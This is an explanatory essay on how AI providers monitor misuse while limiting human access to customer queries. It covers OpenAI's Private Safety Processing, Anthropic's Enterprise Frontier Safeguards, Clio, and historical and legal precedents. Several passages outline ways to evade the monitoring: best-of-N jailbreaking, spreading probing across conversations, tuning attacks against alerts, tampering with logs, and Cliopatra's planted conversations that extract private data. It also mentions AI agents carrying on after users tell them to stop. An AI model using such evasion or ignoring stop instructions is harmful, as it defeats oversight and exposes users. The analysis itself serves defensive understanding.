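| Type of abuse | Automated scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Phishing or malware | 4 | 1 | 2 |
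| Grooming and other child exploitation | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bots and fake accounts | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Pfefferkorn concludes that scanning everything is no "silver bullet", and that encryption would hinder the detection of most abuse much less than governments suppose. Her survey supports the first point fairly well but the second less well, because the numbers are tiny and the answers are opinions. She found many of the respondents through personal contacts, the survey didn't define "most useful", and she warns that the results don't generalise to all online services. She also notes that the results are hard to reconcile with some companies' public claims, such as YouTube's claim that automated systems flagged the vast majority of its spam comments in late 2020.

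User reports have problems of their own. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were actionable.

### Does the finding apply to AI queries?

User reporting, the method that did best in the survey, mostly doesn't carry over to AI. On a messaging service, the person who receives a threat or a scam can report it and show the provider the text. A query to a model has no human recipient. Someone who asks a model for help with malware won't report the request, and the victim sees only the attack and usually can't tell which model, if any, helped produce it.

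People outside the provider can still report some misuse. A patient can complain about a harmful answer from a hospital's chatbot, and the hospital may notice that its bill has jumped because someone stole its key. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained access to Mythos Preview. But these reports depend on someone besides the culprit seeing the misuse or its cost, and no one else will see either when a careful attacker works from their own account.

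The survey is also less reassuring about hacking than its overall result suggests. Of its 12 categories, the one for phishing and malware is closest to the cyberattacks that worry AI providers. It was one of only three categories in which scanning came out ahead among the nine services that scanned content.

Metadata transfers better to AI providers, because they have the same network addresses, account names and records of how often an account acted that all nine providers using metadata looked at. Eight of the nine used metadata against phishing and malware. However, no more than three of the 13 providers ranked it first for any kind of abuse, and several used it to choose cases for human moderators to review. A provider that can't open the content would have to act on the metadata alone.

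A provider that keeps no readable record can also make misuse harder in advance. Seven of the surveyed services capped the size of groups. An AI provider can likewise limit how many requests a new account may send, or check a customer's identity before selling access to its most capable models.

Being unable to read old queries hurts a provider more against some attacks than others. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If the classifier blocks most of them, the provider can see from the number of blocked requests that something is wrong and suspend the account without reading any of them.

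Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave Axios and other reporters a harder case. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Security staff ask such questions every day, so neither may trigger a classifier. There may then be no blocked requests to count, and the volume and timing could look ordinary too. To connect the two conversations, some system has to keep their content, or at least a summary of it.

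The loss also depends on the customer and the model. A bank with its own security team can keep logs of its employees' queries and search them for such patterns, though it can't compare them with other customers' traffic. Nobody does this for an account that a criminal opened alone. If anyone can download the model, the provider gives up little by not looking, because the criminal could run it privately. The objection is strongest for the most capable models, which people can use only through the provider. OpenAI promises zero retention for such models, but it is also testing Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

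## The case for automated detection on records the customer controls

Finding a pattern across many requests takes a stored record, but the provider's staff don't have to read it. OpenAI and Anthropic have designed a compromise for business customers. The record is kept in storage that the customer controls, or under the customer's encryption key, and the provider's software searches it for signs of misuse. If the software finds any, the customer's own staff investigate.

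Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks automated detection on records the customer controls is entirely feasible, because security companies have worked from derived indicators for a generation. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he described the August dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI as one about evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the provider to keep the alert and leave the case records with the customer. On September 1, Anthropic announced a design much closer to OpenAI's.

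### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19, 2026. The company's existing checks for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) score each exchange separately, and PSP adds a check on related exchanges taken together.

1. The customer gets OpenAI's approval and sets up storage that it controls, which OpenAI requires of anyone combining ZDR with PSP.
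2. The model answers requests as usual, and the prompts and replies stay in the customer's storage.
3. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI gives the examples of repeated probing of its safeguards, coordination between accounts, and threats disguised as routine research. PSP is also meant to catch AI agents that exceed their authority, for instance by carrying on after the user has told them to stop.
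4. When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can choose what to show OpenAI.

OpenAI can also hold the records itself. In August it described this as an option under development, in which the customer would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy. Its November documentation describes a version called Private Retention, which OpenAI reserves the right to impose on particular customers in place of ZDR, for models it chooses, after written notice. OpenAI then keeps the content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law".

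The documentation doesn't specify who holds the keys to those logs. Customers can manage the keys for application state, such as saved conversations, but the documentation doesn't extend this option to abuse logs. The legal exception implies that someone can decrypt the logs when necessary. OpenAI might be able to do this itself, or it might have to ask the customer to unlock them.

Private Retention may also keep less than a full record. For two of its main interfaces, OpenAI may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review. Sampling makes patterns across requests harder to find. Suppose OpenAI kept one request in 20, chosen at random, and an attack could be recognised only from two particular requests that each looked harmless. It would keep both in only one case in 400. Keeping all the traffic from a sample of accounts would avoid this problem for those accounts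 but miss the others completely.

PSP doesn't cover everything OpenAI sells. Private Retention works with three of OpenAI's programming interfaces. The interface for agents supports neither Private Retention nor ZDR, although OpenAI cites long agent tasks as a reason for building PSP. Customers can still run their own agents through a supported interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that consumer ChatGPT plans are outside the scheme.

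### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is a way to meet the June retention rule without giving Anthropic the records. It has three controls, and a customer can turn on each one separately.

Customer-owned storage puts the activity data in the customer's account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Customer-managed keys give the customer control of the encryption. With fully automated review, Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends what it flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look. Anthropic says the software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials.

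Because the controls are separate, "using EFS" can mean different things. A company that turned on customer-owned storage but not fully automated review would hold its own logs, but Anthropic's reviewers might still read what the software flagged.

Accounts differ on how long the customer must keep the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reported that the 30-day requirement would remain and only the storage location would change. According to The Stack, customers can store the data under their own retention policies. This matters for detection because a customer that chose to keep data for only two days would hide any attack that took a week.

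Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company for storage, reading and writing the data, and moving data out.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records sit | Customer's infrastructure under ZDR; OpenAI's under Private Retention | Customer's cloud account, if it opts in |
| Who holds the keys | Customer, according to the August preview | Customer, if it opts in |
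| What reads the records | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity of the alert | Not specified in the announcement |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | The flags, for its own staff to review |
| Who reviews the content | Customer's staff; OpenAI's if the customer shares it or the law requires it | Customer's staff, if it opts for fully automated review |
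| Who can cut off access | OpenAI for the account; the customer for its own users and keys | Anthropic for the account; the customer for its own users and keys |

### Availability in late 2026

OpenAI promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, its documentation listed PSP among its data controls and referred customers to a setup guide and to an appendix of the white paper. Access still depends on approval.

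EFS was at an earlier stage, with Anthropic admitting eligible customers in phases and aiming to make it broadly available during the autumn. Anthropic's sign-up form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, warns that filling it in doesn't guarantee access.

In the meantime, Anthropic's temporary ZDR exemption for eligible customers covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but not the Mythos models. Anthropic still runs its instant classifiers and enforcement systems on the exempt traffic.

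### A stolen key

When a thief uses a hospital's API key to plan attacks on other companies, the hospital is the best party to alert. Its security team can find out whether any of its staff are doing such work, whereas a reviewer at Anthropic could only guess. It can cancel the key and check what else the thief reached. It also has strong reasons to act, since it is paying for the thief's queries and its own systems may be the next target.

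But someone has to read the alert, and while a large bank has staff on duty overnight, a small clinic may not open it until Monday. OpenAI's category and severity signal could help here, because the company could suspend the clinic's key before the clinic reacted. But it would be acting without seeing the content, and a false alarm could shut down a chatbot that patients rely on.

A thief with an administrator's login is harder to deal with, because they might be able to delete the stored records or redirect the alerts. The provider could limit the damage by refusing requests whenever it can't write to the customer's storage. It could also keep a fingerprint of each record, which is a short code that would expose later changes without revealing the text. Neither company mentioned such measures when it announced its system.

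### A rogue employee

Suppose an engineer at a bank uses the bank's account to write ransomware for a private sideline. The bank can match the flagged queries to a login and ask the engineer's manager whether anyone assigned the work. An outsider might not be able to tell the engineer from a member of the bank's red team, whose job is to attack the bank's own systems to find weaknesses.

The bank can also respond more precisely, by suspending one employee. If the provider suspended the bank's account, it would interrupt thousands of other employees.

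For this to work, the bank has to be able to tell its users apart, which is difficult when a whole department shares one API key. Anthropic advises customers to store an ID with every call so that they can find the offending content in their own systems. Customers can also choose to send Anthropic the IDs in hashed form, as codes that are hard to reverse. Anthropic could then see that one person had sent 40 suspicious requests without learning who it was, and the bank could look up the code to identify the person.

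Alerts to the employer can still fail. The rogue engineer may be one of the people who receive them, which is a good reason to send them to a team outside engineering. Or the bank may dismiss the engineer quietly to avoid embarrassment, and the engineer can then open a personal account and carry on. A provider that received only the alert's category and severity would not know whom to watch for.

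### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Alerts to the customer do much less good when the customer is responsible for the misuse. Suppose a registered company that pays its bills claims to sell security testing but actually breaks into the systems of its clients' competitors. When the software flags its queries, the full alert goes to the people planning the break-ins. If the alert shows which of their methods the software recognised, they can keep changing their approach until the alerts stop.

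OpenAI then has to decide on enforcement using the category and severity it receives, and it could ban the company on that basis alone. But an honest security-testing firm would probably trigger the same category, and perhaps the same severity, because it does much of the same work with permission.

OpenAI could ask both firms to explain themselves by showing their contracts and the relevant exchanges, but the dishonest one could forge a contract and share only the exchanges that support its story. OpenAI might treat a refusal to share anything as suspicious, but a law firm with privileged documents in its queries might have to refuse too.

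In serious cases OpenAI can resort to Safety Retention, its name for withdrawing a customer's ZDR and reading what its classifiers flag. This restores much of the access a provider has under ordinary retention, but OpenAI tells the customer in writing beforehand, so a guilty customer can stop or move to another provider before anyone starts reading. OpenAI also can't use it to recover earlier queries that exist only in the customer's storage. Safety Retention may therefore be better at disrupting an attack than at establishing what the attacker has already done.

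Anthropic has been less specific. It sends EFS flags to the customer, but its announcement doesn't cover what Anthropic learns or how it would respond if a customer ignored a string of serious flags. A banking representative quoted in the announcement said the design work covered "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". That suggests there are exceptions, but the announcement doesn't list them.

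Eligibility checks reduce the problem considerably. A criminal who opens an account gets the default terms, which allow the provider to store the traffic. Only approved customers get the more private arrangements, and most of these customers are established businesses with a reputation to lose. In the announcement, Anthropic named banks, law firms and payment companies among the organisations it consulted.

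However, providers approve customers before any misuse happens. A front company with good paperwork could pass, and so could an honest firm that later changes owners. A company that makes spyware legally in its home country might not even need to hide what it does. Providers could repeat the checks, or require certain customers to name an independent contact, such as an auditor, who would also receive the alerts.

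Intermediaries create another gap. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer ZDR on the Fable models to their own eligible business customers, and is working to support these products under EFS. Cognition, which makes coding agents, welcomed EFS because "customer data and identities never leave our side". If one of Cognition's customers were a criminal, Cognition would be better placed than Anthropic to notice, but to act it would have to report or remove a paying customer.

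It is also unclear how either system would link the parts of an attack split among several customers. If five front companies each carried out one part, their records would be in five stores under five sets of keys. The software would have to read all five, or carry something from one to the next, such as a numerical summary of the technique. Both companies cite misuse across accounts as a reason for their designs, but neither said in its announcement whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers. Being able to compare customers' queries was one of the main arguments for letting the provider keep them.

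### Clio, which shows staff patterns instead of conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes another way Anthropic had earlier tried to learn from conversations without having staff read them. The provider keeps the conversations, but software groups them and summarizes each group, and staff normally look only at the summaries.

1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
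2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that might identify someone.
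5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that staff can start with "programming" and work down to narrower topics.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations in several languages, with known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so Clio may be less accurate in practice. To test privacy, they had a model look for private information at successive stages and found that very little remained in the finished descriptions.

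Anthropic has also used Clio to find misuse that looked harmless in any single conversation, such as a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Clio revealed errors by the ordinary classifiers too, such as treating the fights in a fantasy role-playing game as real violence.

To ban the spammers, Anthropic's staff had to trace the group back to individual accounts. The safety team's version of Clio lets authorised staff do this, so its privacy protections are weaker when it is used for enforcement. Clio is also better suited to noticing a new kind of abuse than to catching one careful person, because a lone attacker doing something unusual may not belong to any group that meets the minimum size to appear.

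Clio's protections also depend on models following instructions, and *Cliopatra* (2026) showed how an attacker could exploit that. The attacker plants conversations written to be grouped with a victim's, and the group's description then reveals what the victim wrote. *Cliopatra* tested this on artificial medical conversations in its own setup, not on Anthropic's live system. An attacker who knew only the victim's basic demographics and one symptom could extract the medical history in 39% of cases. The success rate approached 100% when the attacker knew more and the system used certain other models. The model meant to check for leaks missed serious ones. An attacker would still need to see Clio's output, which normally stays inside Anthropic unless the company publishes it.

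Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative, *Urania*, with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee limits how much any one record can change the result. For any possible output, the probability of producing it with the record included is at most *e*^ε times the probability without it, and the same holds in reverse. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Urania adds random noise when it groups conversations and picks out keywords, and a model then writes the descriptions from the keywords without seeing the conversations. Adding noise loses some detail, but it makes the guarantee hold even against an attacker who plants conversations.

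Differential privacy can't replace alerts about individual accounts, however, because it is designed to hide what any one account did, and an alert has to reveal that. If the guarantee covers everything one account has sent and ε = 1, including that account's data can multiply the probability of an alarm by at most *e*^ε, or about 2.7. An alarm that would go off by chance one time in 1,000 without the data could go off at most about 2.7 times in 1,000 with it, even if the account's user was planning a major attack. A provider could use such a system to learn that a type of fraud was spreading, but it would need another method to find the people responsible.

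### Who can check what the software does

PSP and EFS both depend on software that reads everything, and their privacy claims are mainly about human access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a provider's systems may have access to data that its employees can't see. The software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, wherever the text is stored.

Customer-managed keys give the customer some control over the provider's access to its records. In the usual arrangement, each record is encrypted with its own key, and a master key in the customer's key-management service encrypts those keys. To read a record, the provider's software asks the service to decrypt that record's key. The service logs each request, so the customer can count how often the software reads its data, and can cut off access by refusing further requests. But the customer can't see what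 the software does with the text afterwards, so a scanner that secretly copied everything could leave the same log as one that only checked for misuse.

A customer could check more if the detection software ran on the customer's own machines, because the customer could then block every outgoing connection except the alerts. It isn't clear whether EFS works that way. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which could mean that customers run it. But Wells Fargo's security chief said that "Anthropic operates the detection", according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic warns of fees for moving data out, which suggests that some data leaves the customer's account. Running the detector on the customer's machines would also weaken safety, since a dishonest customer could study it and learn how to avoid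 it.

The size of the alert limits how much can leak through the official channel. If OpenAI used ten categories and four levels of severity, there would be only 40 possible alerts. Each would carry a little over five bits of information, far too little for a document. The categories also matter because OpenAI would learn something about safety from a "malware development" alert, but a "preparing a merger" alert would be commercially valuable even without any text. OpenAI defines the categories, so customers would want to see the list and hear about changes.

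Confidential computing could prove to a customer which program is reading its records, provided that someone the customer trusts has inspected the program. In August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since produced its white paper, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an arrangement under which four outside organisations are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Someone with access to the running software still has to confirm that it works as the white paper describes.

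Large customers can do part of the checking themselves. A bank could have its red team stage an attack spread over a week of harmless-looking requests from the bank's own account, and see whether an alert arrived. That would test the detection fairly well. The bank has no comparable test for confidentiality, because a hidden copy of its queries on the provider's machines would produce no alert.

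## The case for legal limits and outside inspection

A customer that can't detect a hidden copy of its queries has to trust the provider's claim that none exists. The provider can also change what it promises, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it declined to offer zero data retention on its most capable models. A customer can sue over a broken contract, but only if it learns of the breach. Supporters of legal limits conclude that legislators should decide what a provider may do with queries, and that outsiders should check whether it complies.

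### AT&T's Greenstar programme

American telephone companies faced a similar problem in the 1960s. AT&T controlled its long-distance equipment with tones sent over the same line as the caller's voice. A 2,600-hertz tone disconnected a call, and short bursts of it dialled another number. One blind student could do this by whistling. Others built "blue boxes", which produced the tones and let their owners make long-distance calls for free.

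AT&T responded with a secret monitoring programme called Greenstar. It tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them, according to the publisher's summary of Lapsley's *Exploding the Phone* (2013), a history of the telephone hackers. When the story broke, AT&T acknowledged only that it had monitored "millions" of calls between 1965 and 1970, according to *Sunday February 2, 1975* (1975), a digest of that day's New York Times coverage. Its spokesman couldn't confirm the figure of 1.5 million recordings, which came from The St. Louis Post-Dispatch. An interview with Lapsley, *Their only crime was curiosity*, dates the programme's start to 1962, which may be when planning began.

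The spokesman said that AT&T had found about 500 fraudulent calls in the five years. If so, it found one for every 3,000 calls it recorded and one for every 66,000 it tapped. But the number came from a company under criticism, and it may leave out suspicious calls that AT&T never proved fraudulent.

AT&T had a reasonable motive for monitoring so widely. It wanted to know whether blue boxes were common enough to justify spending a billion dollars on fixing the network, and it couldn't have learned that by watching only people it already suspected. It kept the programme secret because callers who knew about it might have evaded it, which would also have made its statistics unreliable. AI providers have the same reason to hide the details of their classifiers.

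However, AT&T used Greenstar for more than statistics. Prosecutors brought criminal cases that relied on its data while the programme was still secret. Bill Caming, AT&T's lawyer for privacy and fraud, had concluded that the monitoring was legal. No outsider could challenge that opinion until the press exposed Greenstar, about five years after the monitoring AT&T described had ended. A House subcommittee opened hearings on surveillance four days after the Times story, according to the catalogue entry for the House Judiciary Committee's *Surveillance* (1975).

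### Monitoring only after suspicion

Congress addressed this kind of monitoring in 1968, while Greenstar was running. The wiretap law it passed that year generally prohibits intercepting calls, but 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(a)(i) allows employees of communications companies to intercept, use or disclose a communication when this is a necessary part of providing the service or of protecting the company's "rights or property". The same clause bars telephone companies from "service observing or random monitoring", except to check the quality of the service or the equipment.

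In *United States of America v. Michael William Clegg* (1975), the Fifth Circuit ruled on the limits of a phone company's monitoring of a customer. In May 1972, a former employee of Clegg's told Southwestern Bell, part of the AT&T group, that Clegg might be using a blue box. The company monitored Clegg's home and office lines with a device that printed the time and date of every outgoing call and detected blue-box tones. The company found more than 200 illegal calls in about four months. To identify the caller, an investigator also recorded 15 to 20 of them, but only the ringing and the opening greetings.

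The court upheld Clegg's conviction. It accepted that a telephone company "must have some reason to suspect" a particular subscriber before monitoring that person's line. But the company didn't need the stronger evidence that police need for a search warrant, and it could act on the former employee's tip without checking the source's reliability. The court also accepted four months of monitoring, because arresting Clegg early could have alerted the manufacturer and other blue-box users. It stressed how little of Clegg's conversation the company had recorded. In an earlier case, another appeals court had objected when a company taped a customer's calls for three months after it had ample evidence.

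By 1978, AT&T was telling the press that it used a similarly narrow method, taping a small part of a call only once it was sure of fraud. *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system* reports this claim, along with 1,093 arrests for toll fraud in 1977. This suggests telephone companies could catch many offenders without random recording, although toll fraud included simple tricks such as billing a call to a stranger.

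A similar rule for AI would permit some of what Anthropic does and forbid the rest. A reviewer who opens a conversation after a classifier flags it has a reason to suspect that customer. Storing everyone's queries for 30 days and searching them for patterns is closer to Greenstar. But the telephone company could detect a blue box by its tones, without listening to the conversation, whereas a classifier has to read the query. A rule against software reading any AI query before there was suspicion would disable even the instant classifiers, so legislators would probably have to treat automated screening differently from storage and human review.

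### Limits on what a company does with the records

Section 222 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 222), which Congress added in 1996, governs what a telephone company does with the customer records it already has, whereas wiretap law mainly governs how a company obtains a communication. These records include the numbers a customer calls, the services they buy and how much they use them. Without the customer's approval, the company may generally use records that identify them for only one purpose, which is to provide the service that produced the records or services needed for it. It may also use them for billing, to protect its property, and to protect its users and other carriers from fraud or abuse.

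An AI law could copy this structure by letting a provider use queries to answer the customer and detect misuse, but not to design a competing product or find sales leads. The provider would also need a definition of misuse that it couldn't stretch to cover whatever it wanted to know.

Section 222 also protects carriers that have to share confidential information with a competitor. A carrier that receives such information to provide a telecommunications service may use it only for that purpose and may not use it for its own marketing.

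Verizon tested this rule in a dispute with cable companies that had begun selling telephone service. When a Verizon customer switched to a cable company and wanted to keep the same number, the new company had to ask Verizon to transfer it. Verizon used these requests to identify customers who were about to leave, and offered them discounts and gift cards to stay. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ordered it to stop in 2008.

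In *Verizon California v. FCC* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order. Verizon argued that the ban covered only information that a carrier received to provide its own telecommunications service, and that transferring a number to a rival wasn't such a service. The court accepted the FCC's broader reading, under which the new company's service counted too. It also rejected Verizon's claim that the order violated its freedom of speech.

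Verizon had obtained the information legitimately and kept it inside the company, so neither secure storage nor a ban on outside disclosure would have prevented what it did. An AI provider is in a similar position when it sells model access to a company whose coding agent competes with its own. The provider could see how fast that company is growing from the volume of its requests, without reading any of them.

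Rules about use depend on a regulator that can enforce them. The FCC has sometimes done so, as when AT&T agreed to pay $25 million after call-centre workers passed customers' details to phone thieves (Fortune, 2015). But when the press reported that telephone companies had given call records to the National Security Agency, the FCC considered an inquiry under section 222 and then dropped it because it decided it could not investigate further. The maximum fine for a continuing violation was then $1.325 million (Wolfson, 2007), which is small for a company of AT&T's size.

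### Limits on how long records last

European regulators have put more emphasis on deletion. Until 2007 Google kept its search logs indefinitely, with each search tied to an IP address and a cookie, a small file that identifies the browser. In March of that year it promised to anonymise the logs after 18 to 24 months. After the EU's data protection authorities questioned the longer period, it settled on 18 months. In April 2008 those authorities, through a joint body called the Article 29 Working Party, said they saw no justification for search engines to keep personal data beyond six months. Google then cut the period for IP addresses to nine months.

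The companies treated these limits as voluntary, with uneven results. Google removed only part of the IP address after nine months and kept cookie identifiers for 18 months. Yahoo went much further in December 2008, promising to anonymise most of its logs after 90 days. In April 2011 it announced a return to 18 months because it wanted the data to improve its services. Regulators had shown that search engines could work with much shorter retention than they first claimed to need, but Yahoo could still reverse its decision when its business priorities changed.

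A 2006 EU directive required governments to make telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. It didn't cover the content of messages. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down as a disproportionate interference with privacy.

The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. It objected that the directive applied to practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime, and made no exception for those with duties of professional secrecy. The directive also didn't adequately limit which officials could see the records or require a court or independent body to approve access. It applied one storage period to all kinds of data, without an objective test of need.

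Several of these criticisms also apply to a rule of storing every AI query. Anthropic's default storage period is much shorter than the directive's, but its records include the content of queries, which reveals far more. The ruling doesn't prohibit such storage, because it concerned a law that forced companies to keep data, whereas Anthropic set its own rule.

### Which rules reach AI providers today

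Few of the telephone rules apply to queries sent to an AI model. The table shows the likely legal position in late 2026, but courts have not yet decided several of these points.

| Rule | What it restricts | Effect on AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| US wiretap law | Intercepting communications; random monitoring of voice services | Probably little for text sent to the provider's own model |
| Section 222 | Telephone companies' use of customer records | None, because an AI model isn't a telecommunications service |
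| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceptive and unfair business practices | Applies when a provider breaks or misrepresents a promise |
| *Digital Rights Ireland* | Laws that force companies to keep everyone's records | Could limit a future EU law requiring storage of queries |
| The EU's GDPR | Use and storage of personal data | Applies, but not to code or business plans without personal data |
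| EU AI Act | Mainly the safety and documentation of AI systems | Applies, but adds few limits on reading queries |

The wiretap law defines "intercept" as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site. The law is a poor fit for customer queries because federal law generally lets a participant in a conversation record it, and a customer who queries a model is writing to the provider's own system. The ban on random monitoring wouldn't help either, because in the current U.S. Code (2023) it names only wire services, which carry the human voice, while the exception for companies protecting their property covers "wire or electronic" services.

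A provider faces more legal risk when its model processes a conversation between two other people. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to several companies' customer service lines alleged that Google had used AI to eavesdrop on them. A federal judge in California let the case proceed under the state's stricter wiretap law, on the theory that Google had the technical ability to use the conversations for its own purposes. Under this theory, a provider that couldn't read or reuse the data would be legally safer than one that only promised not to.

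The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest authority in the United States. It can act against a company that misleads customers about privacy, and in February 2024 its staff warned that quietly changing terms of service to permit new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive. This authority mainly makes companies keep the promises they choose to make. A provider that openly announces 30 days' storage, as Anthropic did, is much harder to challenge on these grounds. Some industries have stricter rules. For example, federal health privacy law requires a provider that handles patient records for a hospital to sign a contract limiting what it does with those records.

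### What the GDPR and the AI Act add

The GDPR is the strongest general limit now in force, because it restricts what a company does with personal data even if the company has made no promises about it. A company must have a legal basis for using the data, collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and delete the data when that purpose no longer requires it. The GDPR doesn't set a maximum number of days, but a provider that stores queries for 30 days to detect attacks would have to show why a shorter period wouldn't be enough.

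Responsibility depends on who decides what happens to the data. When a bank sends a customer's file to a model and the provider processes it only on the bank's instructions, the bank is the "controller" and the provider is its "processor". The bank then has a right to audit how the provider handles the data. If the provider also reads the file to enforce its own rules, it probably becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. It may also have to explain this use to the people named in the file, who may not know that the bank uses AI.

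The duty to inform people has already been an issue with consumer chats. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, according to a 404 Media investigation described in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors can't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the user lives. OpenAI uses software to remove personal details but acknowledges that the software can miss some. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users about the reviewers, the company didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page.

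Constantin connects this to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that a company collecting people's data must tell them at that point who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them. Under that ruling, hiding usernames from contractors doesn't remove the duty.

Under the GDPR, national regulators can demand documents, enter a company's premises and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, including €9 million for using personal data without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI said it would appeal. The regulator was prepared to act, but the fine came about two years after ChatGPT's release. For a business customer, the GDPR's largest gap is that it covers only personal data. A company's most valuable secret could be unreleased source code that contains nothing about an identifiable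 person.

The EU AI Act does little to fill that gap. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission request information and test models itself. These provisions address whether a model is dangerous and don't set out which employees may read a customer's prompts. Once the act's duties for some high-risk uses apply, such as deciding who gets a loan, businesses must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The logs needn't contain full prompts, but the requirement adds to what companies store.

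### Sam Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for another kind of legal protection in June 2025, after the court's preservation order in the New York Times case. He proposed something like an "AI privilege" and wrote on X that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor".

Legal privilege lets a client stop a court from forcing disclosure of confidential conversations with a lawyer about legal advice. Altman argues that people now take the same kinds of problems to a chatbot, often because they can't afford a professional, and shouldn't lose protection for that reason. Without that protection, people may withhold details they need to mention to get good advice.

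The comparison leaves out the duties the law places on professionals. A privilege restricts what a court can demand. Lawyers also owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, must avoid conflicts of interest, and can lose their licences for breaking these rules. An AI provider could gain a privilege without accepting any of those duties. Its employees could still read the conversations, and the provider could still use them to improve its products if its terms allowed that.

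Altman later described a version of the idea that left OpenAI some access. In a September 2025 post, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, he wrote that automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and that threats to life or plans for a major cyberattack might go to human reviewers. Professional privilege also has exceptions, including one for clients who seek a lawyer's help to commit a crime, but lawyers don't search every client's files for signs of crime.

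The privilege would also help OpenAI when it is sued. The New York Times wanted ChatGPT records because they might show the model reproducing the newspaper's articles. If users' conversations were privileged, publishers and others who sue OpenAI could lose evidence that only OpenAI holds. A legislature could avoid this by giving the privilege to the user alone and letting courts examine anonymised samples. However, removing names doesn't always conceal who wrote a long personal conversation.

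In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude weren't privileged, even though he had used them to prepare material about his defence and then shared it with his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the defendant couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their conversations and might disclose them to the authorities. A provider's decision to keep and read queries may therefore weaken its customers' legal position even if no employee ever opens their records.

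### What the new outside assessors can inspect

Outside inspection is meant to prevent situations like Greenstar, where the only people who knew about the monitoring worked for the company or depended on it. AI companies have begun to allow outside inspection, but mostly of their models.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. This access wouldn't by itself let METR's staff read customers' conversations, since Anthropic says that none of its own staff can read those by default. Anthropic's general description of the access doesn't make clear whether METR's staff may examine the log of who has opened customer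 records. Examining that log would be less intrusive than reading conversations and more useful for checking how Anthropic uses its access to customer records.

OpenAI's arrangement covers monitoring more directly. Four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate its monitoring systems, each within an agreed scope. An assessor could test whether the monitoring catches an attack without checking whether employees misuse the records it creates. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

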